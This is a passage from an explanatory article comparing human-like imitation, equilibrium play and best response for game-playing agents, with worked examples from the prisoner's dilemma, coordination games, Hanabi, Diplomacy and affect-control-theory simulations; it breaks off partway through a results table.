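# Human-like play versus optimal play in agents that interact with people

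## The claim that an agent should play as people do

Human-like play is a design goal for artificial agents that interact with people in settings such as games, negotiations and auctions. A human-like agent chooses the actions that people would choose in the same situation, including their mistakes. The more common goal is optimal play, which means choosing the actions that earn the most. Optimal play is clearly defined only for a given opponent, because the moves that earn the most against a perfect opponent may earn less than other moves against a copy of the agent or against real people.

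Two programs from 2026 show the contrast between playing to win and playing as people do. Ataraxos plays Stratego, a board game in which each side hides the identity of its pieces. Researchers from four American universities built it to win, and it learned by playing 163 million games against itself, as Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports. In *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, Marcus (2026) describes building Chessbook-1 as a sparring partner that plays like a random opponent on the chess site Lichess, at any level of skill, because engines such as Stockfish already supply the strongest possible moves. Chessbook-1 should therefore blunder when it is short of time, as people do.

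### Games, equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A game consists of the players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how well each player does under each combination of strategies. When there are two players with only a few strategies each, a table of payoffs can describe the whole game.

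The most studied example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two people, Ann and Ben, cannot consult each other, and each must either cooperate or defect. *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (Jung and Hoey, 2017) uses the smallest whole-number payoffs that make the game a prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's.

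| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Ben defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns her more in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperating. If Ben cooperates with probability *p*, Ann can expect 2*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from defecting, which is one point more whatever *p* is. Ben faces the same payoffs, so if both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get by cooperating.

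A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given way of playing by the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best response to anything Ben might do, which is unusual. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response depends on the opponent. Paper is best against someone who favours rock, and rock is best against someone who favours scissors. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. A player who switched to cooperation alone would drop from 1 to 0. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at random, with equal chances of each throw. Nobody can beat this strategy on average, but it also gains nothing on average from an opponent who throws rock too often. Rock-paper-scissors is a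 zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, but the prisoner's dilemma is not, because both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

People often cooperate anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes an experiment at the Rand Corporation in 1950, in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times to see whether people would learn to reach the equilibrium. The players did not settle into constant defection. The mathematician John Nash objected that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single one, and a player in a long series has a selfish reason to cooperate early, since the partner may return the favour. That reason is absent when strangers play once anonymously, yet many people still cooperate. *The Role of Payoff Parameters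 for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports on eight versions played for real money, in which participants were not told how earlier games had turned out. Between 28% and 64% of them cooperated, depending on the payoffs and on where the researchers had recruited them.

Some of this behavior may not be error. The payoffs in such experiments are sums of money, and Gächter and colleagues do not claim that their participants care only about money. Someone who cooperates may also value what the other person earns, whereas a chess player who leaves a queen undefended has made a mistake. Human-like play includes both kinds of departure from the highest payoff, and the case for copying people differs between them. An agent that copies people's willingness to cooperate may help a teammate a good deal, but copying their blunders helps very little.

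### Learning from copies and learning from people

Self-play trains an agent by having it play copies of itself, often past versions, and reinforcing the moves that lead to wins. The 163 million Stratego games are an example. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, credit the method with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. Because the process needs no human players, an agent can become excellent at playing against copies of itself without ever having played a person.

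Behaviour cloning trains an agent to imitate people. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as ordinary supervised learning, like training a network to label photographs, except that each example pairs a situation with the action a demonstrator took there. In the version used in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), the network assigns a probability to every available action, and training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the action the person chose.

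Suppose a hundred players reach the same chess position, and seventy recapture with a pawn, twenty recapture with a knight, and ten miss the capture. The average penalty is lowest when the network assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so an agent that draws its moves from those probabilities will miss the capture one time in ten, as the people did. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) stresses that imitation learning generally aims to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour rather than find better strategies, and that flawed demonstrators pass on their flaws. This is a problem for an engineer who wants a good driver or surgeon, but it is the reason a developer who wants human-like play would use imitation learning.

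### Jung and Hoey's argument

Jung and Hoey, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo, hope to eventually build agents that people could accept as authentic members of a society of humans and machines. They argue for human-like play in only a few sentences.

Jung and Hoey observe that many important activities have the form of a game, and give auctions and elections as examples. In an auction, the bidders are the players, and the winner's payoff is what the lot is worth to them minus the price. In an election, the voters are the players, and each voter's payoff depends on who wins. They argue that an agent that can stand in for a person in such a game, and that makes decisions roughly as a person does, should predict what people will do. They add that people behave differently when they know they are playing against a machine, citing a 1996 experiment by Kiesler, Sproull and Waters,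 and that this is undesirable in many applications. They conclude that an agent better at playing like humans is "therefore better at playing with humans".

The "therefore" needs more support. Whether people know they are playing a machine depends on what someone has told them or what they have guessed, while human-like play changes only the agent's moves. The conclusion would follow if the agent could pass for a person, or if people who knew it was a machine still responded to human-like play as they would to a person's. Jung and Hoey argue for neither. Their simulations only match artificial agents with one another, so they bear on prediction but not on the rest of the argument.

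The claim that an agent should play as people do combines three claims: that a human-like agent predicts people better, that it is a better partner for them, and that they accept it more readily as an opponent. Any one could be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

To test the claim about prediction, researchers need records of human decisions that the model has not seen, and rival forecasts to compare it with, including the forecast that everyone plays the equilibrium. The standard measure in chess is move-matching accuracy, the share of recorded positions in which the model's top choice is the move the person made. *Chessformer* (2026) introduces a model of human chess called Maia-3 and applies this measure to 884,049 positions from fast online games. The test set leaves out the first ten moves of each game, because a model can easily memorise openings, and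 positions after a player's clock has dropped below thirty seconds, when human moves become erratic. A similar test for an auction would compare forecast bids or prices with real ones, and one for an election would compare forecast votes with actual votes. A model might predict totals well but individuals badly, because errors about single bidders or voters can cancel out.

Testing the claim about partnership requires having real people play with the agent and measuring what each pair achieves. If a behaviour clone does better with people than a self-play agent does, then knowing something about people helps, but copying them may still not be the best use of that knowledge. Carroll and colleagues tested both possibilities in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. They compared self-play agents, a behaviour clone of human players,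 and an agent that had learned by trial and error to score as high as possible with such a clone as its partner. For copying to be the right goal, the clone would have to do at least about as well with people as the third agent.

Acceptance is the hardest of the three to test because two influences on people's behaviour usually occur together: how the opponent plays (the opponent effect) and what people are told about it (the information effect). *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) separates them. Participants bid in a live auction against a human, an agent that imitates human bidding, or an agent that aims to bid well against humans. The researchers varied the description of the opponent separately, without lying, so that people who faced the same opponent had read different things about it. Only a design of this kind can show whether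 human-like moves change anything once people know they face a machine. That case also matters most in practice, at least in Europe, where, as Ferraz and Houf point out, the EU's AI Act gives people a right to know that they are dealing with a machine but does not settle what else they should be told. Bids are still indirect evidence of acceptance, and a fuller test would also ask people whether they trusted the opponent, or observe whether they came back to play it again.

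### The rival view: respond to people, don't copy them

*Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) surveys negotiating agents that Kraus and her colleagues built over many years. Much like Jung and Hoey, Kraus starts from the premise that people make mistakes, are influenced by cognitive, social and cultural factors, and do not follow equilibrium strategies. Unlike them, she proposes giving the agent a human model, meaning any model that predicts what people will do, and having the agent choose the action that best serves its own goals given those predictions. *Predicting Human Decision-Making* (Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2018) extends this approach to settings ranging from pure conflict to full cooperation.

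A bargaining game with invented numbers shows how imitating people, predicting them and responding to them differ. One player proposes how to split ten points. The other accepts, or refuses and leaves both with nothing. Suppose people accept an offer of five points 95% of the time, an offer of three 60% of the time, and an offer of one 15% of the time. A predictor reports those rates. An imitator proposes whatever people usually offer, whether or not that offer earns the most. An agent that responds to people multiplies what it would keep by the chance of acceptance. This gives 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 for an offer of five, 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 for an offer of three, and 9 × 0.15 = 1.35 for an offer of one, so the agent offers five. An equilibrium agent assumes that the other player will take any gain over nothing, so it offers one and earns 1.35 points on average.

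Several of the agents in Kraus's survey work on this principle. One of them, SIGAL, uses machine learning to predict which offers people will make and accept and when they will reveal private information, then feeds these predictions into a decision tree that selects its move. Kraus still considers equilibrium play useful in security games, such as scheduling airport patrols so that an attacker cannot anticipate them. She suggests that it suits these games because the attacker makes only one choice, while a negotiator makes many.

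Designing an agent to respond well to people, rather than copy them, requires deciding who should benefit. Kraus's stated goal is to maximise the agent's own score. In the bargaining example, this goal makes the agent generous, because people punish stingy offers. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, it makes the agent defect against everyone, including people who cooperate, while a behaviour clone would cooperate about as often as people do. Anyone who cares about the human partner's payoff therefore has some reason to prefer the clone in that game. When both sides share a score, as in Overcooked, this conflict disappears and the case for responding well is much stronger.

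The approach also depends on the quality of its human model. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) says that a best response to a perfect human model would be ideal, but that in practice training tends to fit the agent to the model's imperfections. The agent then does well against habits that no real person has. Good models also take a lot of work, and Kraus reports that moving a negotiating agent to a new setting or culture requires fresh data and many adjustments. A behaviour clone needs human records just as much, but its training doesn't reward it for exploiting the errors in them.

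Some researchers combine human-like and optimal play. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) analyses "imitate-then-commit" strategies, in which the agent copies people only long enough to learn what kind of partner it has, then commits to a strategy meant to draw that partner towards a result good for both. The analysis assumes that the partner's strategy does well whatever the agent does. Under that assumption, the agent needs only enough human records to imitate the opening of an exchange, which is a much smaller task than learning to imitate people throughout.

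## Theory: when imitation, equilibrium play and best response come apart

Imitating people, playing an equilibrium and playing the best response to people sometimes lead to the same action, in which case a designer doesn't need to choose among them. Whether they do depends mostly on how much the players' interests conflict and how many equilibria the game has.

### Why self-play is safe in two-player zero-sum games

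A cautious player can choose the strategy whose worst possible result is least bad. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in a zero-sum game with two players and finitely many actions, this caution does not reduce the player's result against a perfect opponent, because the most that one player can guarantee equals the lowest result the other can hold them to. Every equilibrium strategy in such a game therefore also has the best possible worst case.

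Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) explain in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that this is why self-play works so well in games like Go. If self-play converges, each copy is playing a best response to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium. The minimax guarantee then holds against any opponent, including people the agent has never met. In a game where neither side starts with an advantage, the agent will not lose on average.

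The guarantee limits the agent's losses but does not ensure the largest possible winnings. Human mistakes can only help the agent in a zero-sum game, but they can hurt it when both players share one payoff. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the zero-sum game, the agent makes a move that should earn it 3 points against a perfect opponent, but the person errs and the agent gets 7. In the shared-payoff game, the agent makes the move that should earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but the partner errs and they get 1, the lowest possible score.

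The number of players matters as much as whether the game is zero-sum. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. It is still zero-sum, but players need temporary allies to do well. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk and have to signal through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent that learned this version entirely by self-play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that DORA was superhuman in a two-player variant but played the full game poorly with anyone except its own copies. A second DORA, trained the same way from a different random starting point, could not compete in a game with six copies of the first. The two runs had apparently reached different equilibria, and some equilibria worked far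 better than others with human-like players.

### Many conventions work, and people use few of them

Lerer and Peysakhovich define a convention as one of several equilibria that a group could have adopted. They trained groups of ten simulated drivers on a small grid, rewarding them for reaching destinations and penalizing collisions. Over twenty training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Drivers did well with others from the same run, but a driver from a left-hand run did badly among nine from a right-hand run.

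With only two possible conventions, self-play would have an even chance of reaching the right one. In another of their tasks, a speaker uses one of twenty symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark, and all work equally well. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that unlimited computing power would not solve this problem, because every convention earns the same reward. An agent that learned to communicate without human data would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

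Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Carroll and colleagues describe self-play agents that came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, which no person would guess. The best self-play methods average 24.61 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reports that a self-play agent averaged 10.16 with partners that imitated human players.

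Sometimes self-play also fails to find a convention that is better for everyone. In a game that Lerer and Peysakhovich adapted from the Stag Hunt, two agents can collect plants for 1 point each or meet at a stag for 5 points each. Hunting alone earns nothing, and early in training the partner seldom turns up, so both agents learn to collect plants. No pair trained by ordinary self-play learned to hunt together.

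A small amount of human data can be enough to pick out the right convention. With two observed moves per driver, self-play in the driving game settled on the correct side of the road, although an agent could not have learned to drive by imitating so few moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the group is already playing some equilibrium, so the agent only has to find out which one. Carroll and colleagues reject this assumption for people, because people make mistakes.

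### A coordination game in numbers

Two people meet in a narrow corridor, and each steps to their own left or right. If both go left, they pass and get 1 point each. If both go right, they get 1.2 each, because that side has slightly more room. If they choose differently, they collide and get 0. Suppose people go left 90% of the time.

An agent that meets such people can expect to score 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 by going left and 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12 by going right. Self-play training doesn't depend on how often people go left. Going left is better only if the partner does so more than 1.2 / 2.2 = 54.5% of the time, and two copies that start by choosing at random go left only half the time. Going right therefore scores 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 on average and going left 0.5, so both copies shift towards the right, which raises the expected score for going right further. They end up always going right and score 1.2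 each, the highest score the game allows, but the same agent averages 0.12 with people.

An imitator goes left 90% of the time and earns 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.822, the same as another person would. The best response is to always go left, which earns 0.9. It follows the human convention but avoids the occasional step to the right, which is a mistake in this game. Imitation earns 0.702 more than self-play, and best response adds another 0.078, so nine tenths of the possible gain comes from knowing which side people use.

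### Matching pennies in numbers

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The agent wins 1 point from the opponent if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose people show heads 60% of the time. If the agent shows heads with probability *q*, the coins match with probability 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), so the agent's average result is 0.4*q* − 0.2.

If people keep showing heads 60% of the time, the equilibrium strategy, *q* = 0.5, earns 0 points per round, an imitator with *q* = 0.6 earns 0.04, and the best response, always showing heads, earns 0.2. But an opponent who notices the agent's habits can switch to always showing tails. The imitator then loses 0.2 points per round, the best responder loses 1, and the equilibrium player still earns 0.

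| Agent's strategy | Coordination game, with people | Matching pennies, people who do not adapt | Matching pennies, an opponent who adapts fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium from self-play | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation | 0.822 | 0.04 | −0.2 |
| Best response | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1 |

Even partial adaptation removes the advantage. If the opponent deliberately shows tails in more than one round in six and otherwise plays as before, heads come up less than half the time overall. The imitator and the best responder then both earn less than the equilibrium player. An agent could keep updating its strategy, but its opponent could do the same, and equilibrium play is the safe choice for both.

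Imitation comes second in every column of the table. Judged on reward alone, it appeals to a designer who doesn't know what kind of game or opponent the agent will face, because it never comes last.

### A penalty for leaving human play

A designer can also choose a point between imitation and best response. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, do this by having the agent maximise

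expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ τ).

Here π is the agent's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each action. The anchor policy τ is the imitation of human play, usually a behaviour clone. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for leaving it. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*) / τ(*a*)), summed over the actions *a*.

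The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. In the corridor, always going left has a divergence of ln(1 / 0.9) = 0.105 from human play, and always going right has one of ln(1 / 0.1) = 2.303. Dropping a rare human mistake therefore produces little divergence, and breaking the convention produces about twenty-two times as much.

The best policy under this penalty has a simple form. Write Q(*a*) for the expected reward of action *a*, given how the others play. At the optimum, the agent cannot gain by moving a little probability from one action to another, so the marginal value of probability, Q(*a*) − λ ln(π(*a*) / τ(*a*)) − λ, must be the same for every action. Solving for π(*a*) gives

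π(*a*) proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(Q(*a*) / λ).

The agent multiplies the human probability of each action by exp(reward / λ), then divides by the total. In the corridor with λ = 0.5, left gets a weight of 0.9 × exp(0.9 / 0.5) = 5.445 and right gets 0.1 × exp(0.12 / 0.5) = 0.127. The agent therefore goes left 97.7% of the time and earns about 0.88 on average. After the penalty, its objective is 0.859, compared with 0.847 for always going left and 0.822 for pure imitation. With λ = 5 it goes left 91.3% of the time, which is close to imitation, and with λ = 0.1 it goes left more than 99.9% of the time. The effect of λ depends on the scale of the payoffs, so if every payoff were ten times as large, λ would have to be ten times as large to produce the same behavior.

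The formula makes the agent less generous than people in the same way that it makes the agent less prone to their mistakes. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating. If half of all people cooperate, an agent with λ = 0.5 will cooperate only 12% of the time, and one with λ = 2 will do so 38% of the time. A designer who wants the agent to keep people's generosity but not their mistakes has to put the partner's payoff into the reward.

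Some researchers reverse the divergence and use KL(τ ‖ π), which grows without limit as the agent's probability of choosing an action that people use approaches zero. The penalty for always going left in the corridor would then be infinite. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form mattered little for their purposes.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, apply the reversed form to driving. Their simulated cars learned by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. This reward does not rule out driving in reverse or on the wrong side. Cornelisse and colleagues then tested each car in recorded human traffic. Cars trained by unanchored self-play caused a collision in 2.1% of trials, compared with 0.7% for cars anchored to a clone of 30 minutes of human driving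 and 1.6% for an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving. With only ten minutes of human data, anchoring reduced the collisions that the car caused to 1.4% but raised collisions of all kinds from 2.7% to 3.9%. The recorded drivers could not react to the car, so these figures measure how well it fits human habits, not how people would respond to it.

### From a fixed human model to piKL-hedge

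The corridor calculation assumed that people's behaviour stays fixed. In matching pennies, an agent that relies on this assumption can be exploited. If it has λ = 0.5 and expects people to show heads 60% of the time, it will show heads 77% of the time. It earns 0.11 per round from people who do not adapt, but an opponent who adapts can take 0.54 per round from it, more than from a pure imitator. The agent can protect itself against such opponents only if its calculation includes their responses.

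Jacob and colleagues' algorithm, piKL-hedge, makes that calculation by simulated repetition. It builds on hedge, an older method for finding equilibria. In each iteration, every simulated player draws an action from its current policy. The algorithm then updates, for each action a player could have taken, the average reward it would have earned against everything the others have drawn so far. Actions with higher averages become more likely in the next iteration. PiKL-hedge adds the anchor to this rule, so that in iteration *t* a player chooses action *a* with probability proportional to

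exp( (Q(*a*) + λ ln τ(*a*)) / (κ + λ) ),

where Q(*a*) is now the running average and κ is a "temperature" that shrinks as iterations accumulate. Once κ is negligible, this is the same formula as before, except that the others' behaviour has adjusted too. The agent plays its average policy over all iterations. In Diplomacy the whole procedure runs afresh on every turn. A cloned network proposes up to thirty plausible actions for each player, and a second network estimates how good the resulting positions are.

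If the anchor gives every action the same probability, piKL-hedge approaches a quantal response equilibrium. In that model, the probability that people choose an action falls exponentially with the reward they give up by choosing it, and everyone takes everyone else's errors into account. An anchor cloned from human play adds information about which errors people tend to make.

Choosing λ is harder when the same value applies to every player. Suppose both players in the corridor have λ = 0.5 and the same human anchor. The only stable outcome is for both to go left 98.4% of the time. With λ = 0.1 for both, going left is still stable, but so is an outcome in which both almost always go right, because the anchor is too weak to rule out a convention that people don't use. The simulated people need a large λ to play like humans, but the agent needs a small one to score well.

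Bakhtin and colleagues separate these two requirements in DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). Each simulated player draws its λ from a probability distribution at every iteration, so the agent plans for players ranging from near-copies of the clone to ones that optimize almost entirely for reward. The agent itself plays with a low λ. In the main Diplomacy experiments, the simulated players drew λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability, and the agent played at 0.0001. On the opening turn both used higher values, which made the openings more varied and more human.

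Imitation, equilibrium play and best response are extreme settings of this method. High values for every player give behaviour cloning, and values near zero for every player give an ordinary equilibrium. A high value for the other players and a value near zero for the agent give the best response to the clone.

Bakhtin and colleagues argue against playing a full best response to the clone because people are less likely than their clones to make very bad moves, so an agent should not count on such moves. This adds to the risk of fitting the agent to the clone's imperfections. They tested two DiL-piKL agents, which stop short of a best response, and an approximate best response to the clone in seven-player games against a varied pool of other programs. The DiL-piKL agents scored 28% and 29%, and the approximate best response scored 18%, where an average player would score 14.3%. The DiL-piKL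 agents also finished ahead of the approximate best response in a later tournament with people.

These agents used the anchor throughout self-play training and when choosing moves. Starting from a human clone and continuing with ordinary self-play works less well, because the agent drifts away from human conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues saw the same thing in Hanabi, where clones that continued training without the penalty became weak, incompatible with human play, or both.

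### What the convergence theorems guarantee

In their most general theorem, Jacob and colleagues prove that, for any number of players and any mix of interests, piKL-hedge ends up no further from the anchor, measured by KL divergence, than the largest possible reward divided by λ. In the corridor with λ = 5, this limit is 1.2 / 5 = 0.24, which is a real restriction. With λ = 0.5 it is 2.4, which excludes nothing, because even an agent that always goes right is only 2.303 from the anchor. The agent still stays close to people in that case because the rewards also favour their convention.

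For two-player zero-sum games, Jacob and colleagues also prove that the average policies come close to an ordinary equilibrium. Neither player could gain more than λ × ln(1 / *m*) by changing policy while the other does not, where *m* is the anchor's probability for its rarest action. This bound limits how much safety the agent gives up by staying near human play. Take matching pennies with λ = 0.5 and suppose that people show heads 60% of the time in either role. The possible gain is then at most 0.5 × ln(1 / 0.4) = 0.46 points per round. In the game's actual solution, the matcher shows heads 56% of the time, the opponent shows heads 48% of the time, and the largest possible gain is 0.12.

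Regret is the difference between a player's total reward and what the best single policy would have earned over the same rounds, where reward includes the penalty for leaving the anchor. Bakhtin and colleagues prove that under DiL-piKL, total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, whatever the other players do, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. In two-player zero-sum games, they also prove that the policies themselves, not just their averages, converge to the unique equilibrium of the game with penalties.

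The minimax guarantee still does not hold in games that involve cooperation. With more than two players or shared interests, low regret ensures only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would have done better by committing in advance to one fixed action. A game may have many such equilibria, including conventions that nobody uses. In the corridor, keeping to either side of the passage qualifies.

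The theorems also take the anchor as given. An agent with a bad clone converges just as reliably as one with a good clone, so experiments are needed to test whether real people play anything like the anchor. Dizdarević and colleagues, who use a similar penalty, say there is strong evidence that it produces human-like agents, but they still list a deeper theoretical understanding as an open problem.

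### Which conditions favour which goal

An equilibrium strategy learned through self-play is the natural choice when two players' interests are completely opposed and the opponent can learn. When interests coincide and several conventions are possible, an agent has to follow the convention people use, so either imitation or best response will usually do better than self-play. When interests partly overlap, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the choice also depends on whose payoff the designer cares about.

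When people adapt, best response becomes risky in matching pennies, but in a coordination game their adaptation can help an agent that starts with the wrong convention. Suppose a person meets the same agent in a corridor every day, and the agent always goes right. At first, the agent scores 0.78 points a day less than it would by always going left. If the person eventually switches to the right for good, the agent earns 1.2 points on each later day, instead of the 1 point it would earn if the person had settled on going left and it did the same. Always going right is then the better strategy overall if the days after the switch outnumber those before it by more than about four to one. This cannot work for a car in traffic, because it keeps meeting strangers and would crash long before it changed anyone's habits.

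Best response depends much more on the human model than imitation does, because a small error in the model can reverse its choice. If the matcher wrongly estimates that people show heads 45% of the time, its best response is always to show tails, and it loses 0.2 points per round, while an imitator working from the same estimate loses 0.02. Errors matter less in the corridor, where any estimate above 54.5% leads to the correct choice, but they can matter much more in larger games. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, found that agents trained on weak clones did worse with simulated people than self-play agents did, in the same kitchen game that Carroll and colleagues used. They got better results from human models that started as near-optimal players and then learned from human records, on the assumption that people are closer to optimal than to random.

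Dizdarević and colleagues' Hanabi tests show how much the amount of human data matters. The agents had 1,858 two-player games to learn from, and their test partners were stronger models of human play based on more than 100,000 games.

| Agent in two-player Hanabi | Average score out of 25 | Error in predicting human moves (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour clone | 2.12 | 0.86 |
| Self-play, no human data | 10.16 | 12.60 |
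| Self-play with a penalty for leaving the clone | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Best response to the clone | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Off-belief learning, no human data | 21.04 | 1.33 |

The clone predicts people best and plays worst, partly because three mistakes end a game with a score of zero. The best response shows the opposite pattern, and it scored 22.59 when its clone was trained on the full dataset. With three players and a clone trained on 1,221 games, it fell behind the penalised agent, 11.89 to 14.03. That fits the idea that an anchor helps more when the human model is weak. However, the strongest two-player agent used off-belief learning, a method for cooperating with unfamiliar partners that needs no human data. A small set of human records may therefore help less than training that discourages private conventions. The test partners were also trained by penalised self-play, so the ranking might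 differ with real players.

The remaining condition is the agent's purpose. Someone who needs a stand-in for a person, to forecast an auction or try out a new rule, should judge the agent by how well it predicts people. *S1CogBench* (2026), which tests AI models on psychology experiments, found that predicting people well can conflict with earning rewards. In a planning task, a version of Qwen earned the most of any open model tested but predicted human choices worse than a model that gave every option the same probability.

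A stand-in should also play about as well as the people it represents, but clones of strong players often play worse than those players. Search with a moderate penalty for departing from the clone's policy can correct this with little loss of predictive accuracy. In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues' agent with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. In chess and Go, a similar kind of search improved the predictions.

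## Simulation: do artificial players reproduce human patterns?

The easiest way to test whether an agent plays as people do is to let copies of it play each other and check whether the patterns seen in human experiments appear. Jung and Hoey tested their agents this way in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where each player plays against several neighbours at once.

### Five regularities of human play

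In the networked prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses once per round to cooperate or defect, and that choice applies to all of their neighbours. The player's score is the sum of the payoffs from these interactions. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* describes an experiment in which 169 engineering students in Madrid played this game in April 2009, on a square grid where everyone had eight neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector facing a cooperator earned 10 cents, and all other payoffs were zero.

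Jung and Hoey take five regularities from a later comparison of several such experiments:

1. Once players have more than two neighbours, the shape of the network hardly affects how much they cooperate.
2. Cooperation starts at 55–70%, falls for about twenty rounds, then levels off at 20–40%.
3. Cooperating earns less on average than defecting.
4. The largest group of players are "moody conditional cooperators". They cooperate more often when more of their neighbours have just cooperated, and also when they have just cooperated themselves.
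5. The other players fall into four smaller groups. Some mostly cooperate or mostly defect, and very few always do one or the other.

The first regularity has exceptions. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) describes a human experiment on fixed rings in which cooperation held up whenever the ratio of the benefit of cooperating to its cost exceeded the number of neighbours.

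### Affect control theory and BayesACT

Jung and Hoey's BayesACT agents are based on affect control theory, which the sociologist David Heise first formalised. According to the theory, people in a culture share feelings about roles and actions, and behave in ways that keep events consistent with those feelings. Surveys measure each feeling on three scales from −4.3 to 4.3: evaluation (bad to good), potency (weak to strong) and activity (calm to lively). English speakers rate a professor at 1.7, 1.8 and 0.5, and a student at 1.8, 0.7 and 1.2. Professors therefore seem about as nice as students, but more powerful and less active.

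Events shift these impressions. A professor who yells at a student seems less nice than professors usually do, and more active. The theory describes an event with nine numbers, three each for the actor, the behaviour and the person on the receiving end. Equations estimated from surveys predict how the event changes them. If *f* stands for the usual ratings and τ for the ratings after the event, the deflection is

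*D* = Σ (*f*ᵢ − τᵢ)², summed over the nine numbers.

High deflection means that the event was unexpected. The theory predicts that people will choose behaviour that keeps deflection low.

A BayesACT agent holds probability distributions over its own identity and its opponent's. By default, these are mixtures of "friend" and "scrooge". In *Grounding social interactions with affective intelligence in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Jung, Hoey and colleagues (2015) calculated the behaviour with the least deflection for each pairing of these identities, then measured its squared distance from "collaborate with" (cooperating) and "abandon" (defecting).

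| Agent | Opponent | Distance from cooperating | Distance from defecting | Closer move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Friend | 0.4 | 23.9 | Cooperate |
| Friend | Scrooge | 1.7 | 10.5 | Cooperate |
| Scrooge | Friend | 8.5 | 4.2 | Defect |
| Scrooge | Scrooge | 9.6 | 2.7 | Defect |

The agent also has a reward, its score in the game. It searches possible behaviours, favouring those with low deflection, and picks the one with the highest expected reward among those it has examined. A longer search finds behaviours with higher expected rewards. In one group of Jung and Hoey's simulations, raising the time limit from zero to ten seconds reduced cooperation from 50% to 39%. After each round, the agent updates its estimates of both identities, so if an opponent keeps defecting, the agent's estimate of that opponent gradually moves towards "scrooge".

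BayesACT can represent only one opponent, so for the networked game Jung and Hoey had each agent treat its neighbours as a single opponent whose behaviour was the average of theirs.

### Were four of the five regularities replicated?

In each simulation, Jung and Hoey had 169 agents of one type play 60 rounds on a network. They used a 13-by-13 grid and two random networks, in which agents had 5.14 and 8.48 neighbours on average, and three payoff tables that differed in how tempting it was to defect. They tested six versions of BayesACT, combining three time limits with two sets of sentiments, the default set and one from a survey of people who had played the game. They compared these with eleven versions of an agent that copies a random neighbour with a fixed probability and otherwise copies the highest scorer among its neighbours and itself. With 20 repetitions of each combination, they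 ran 3,060 simulations.

| Regularity and measure | Default BayesACT | Survey-fitted BayesACT | Imitators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network makes no detectable difference (share of rounds) | 96.1% | 90.7% | 5.6% |
| Cooperation falls, then levels off | No | No | No |
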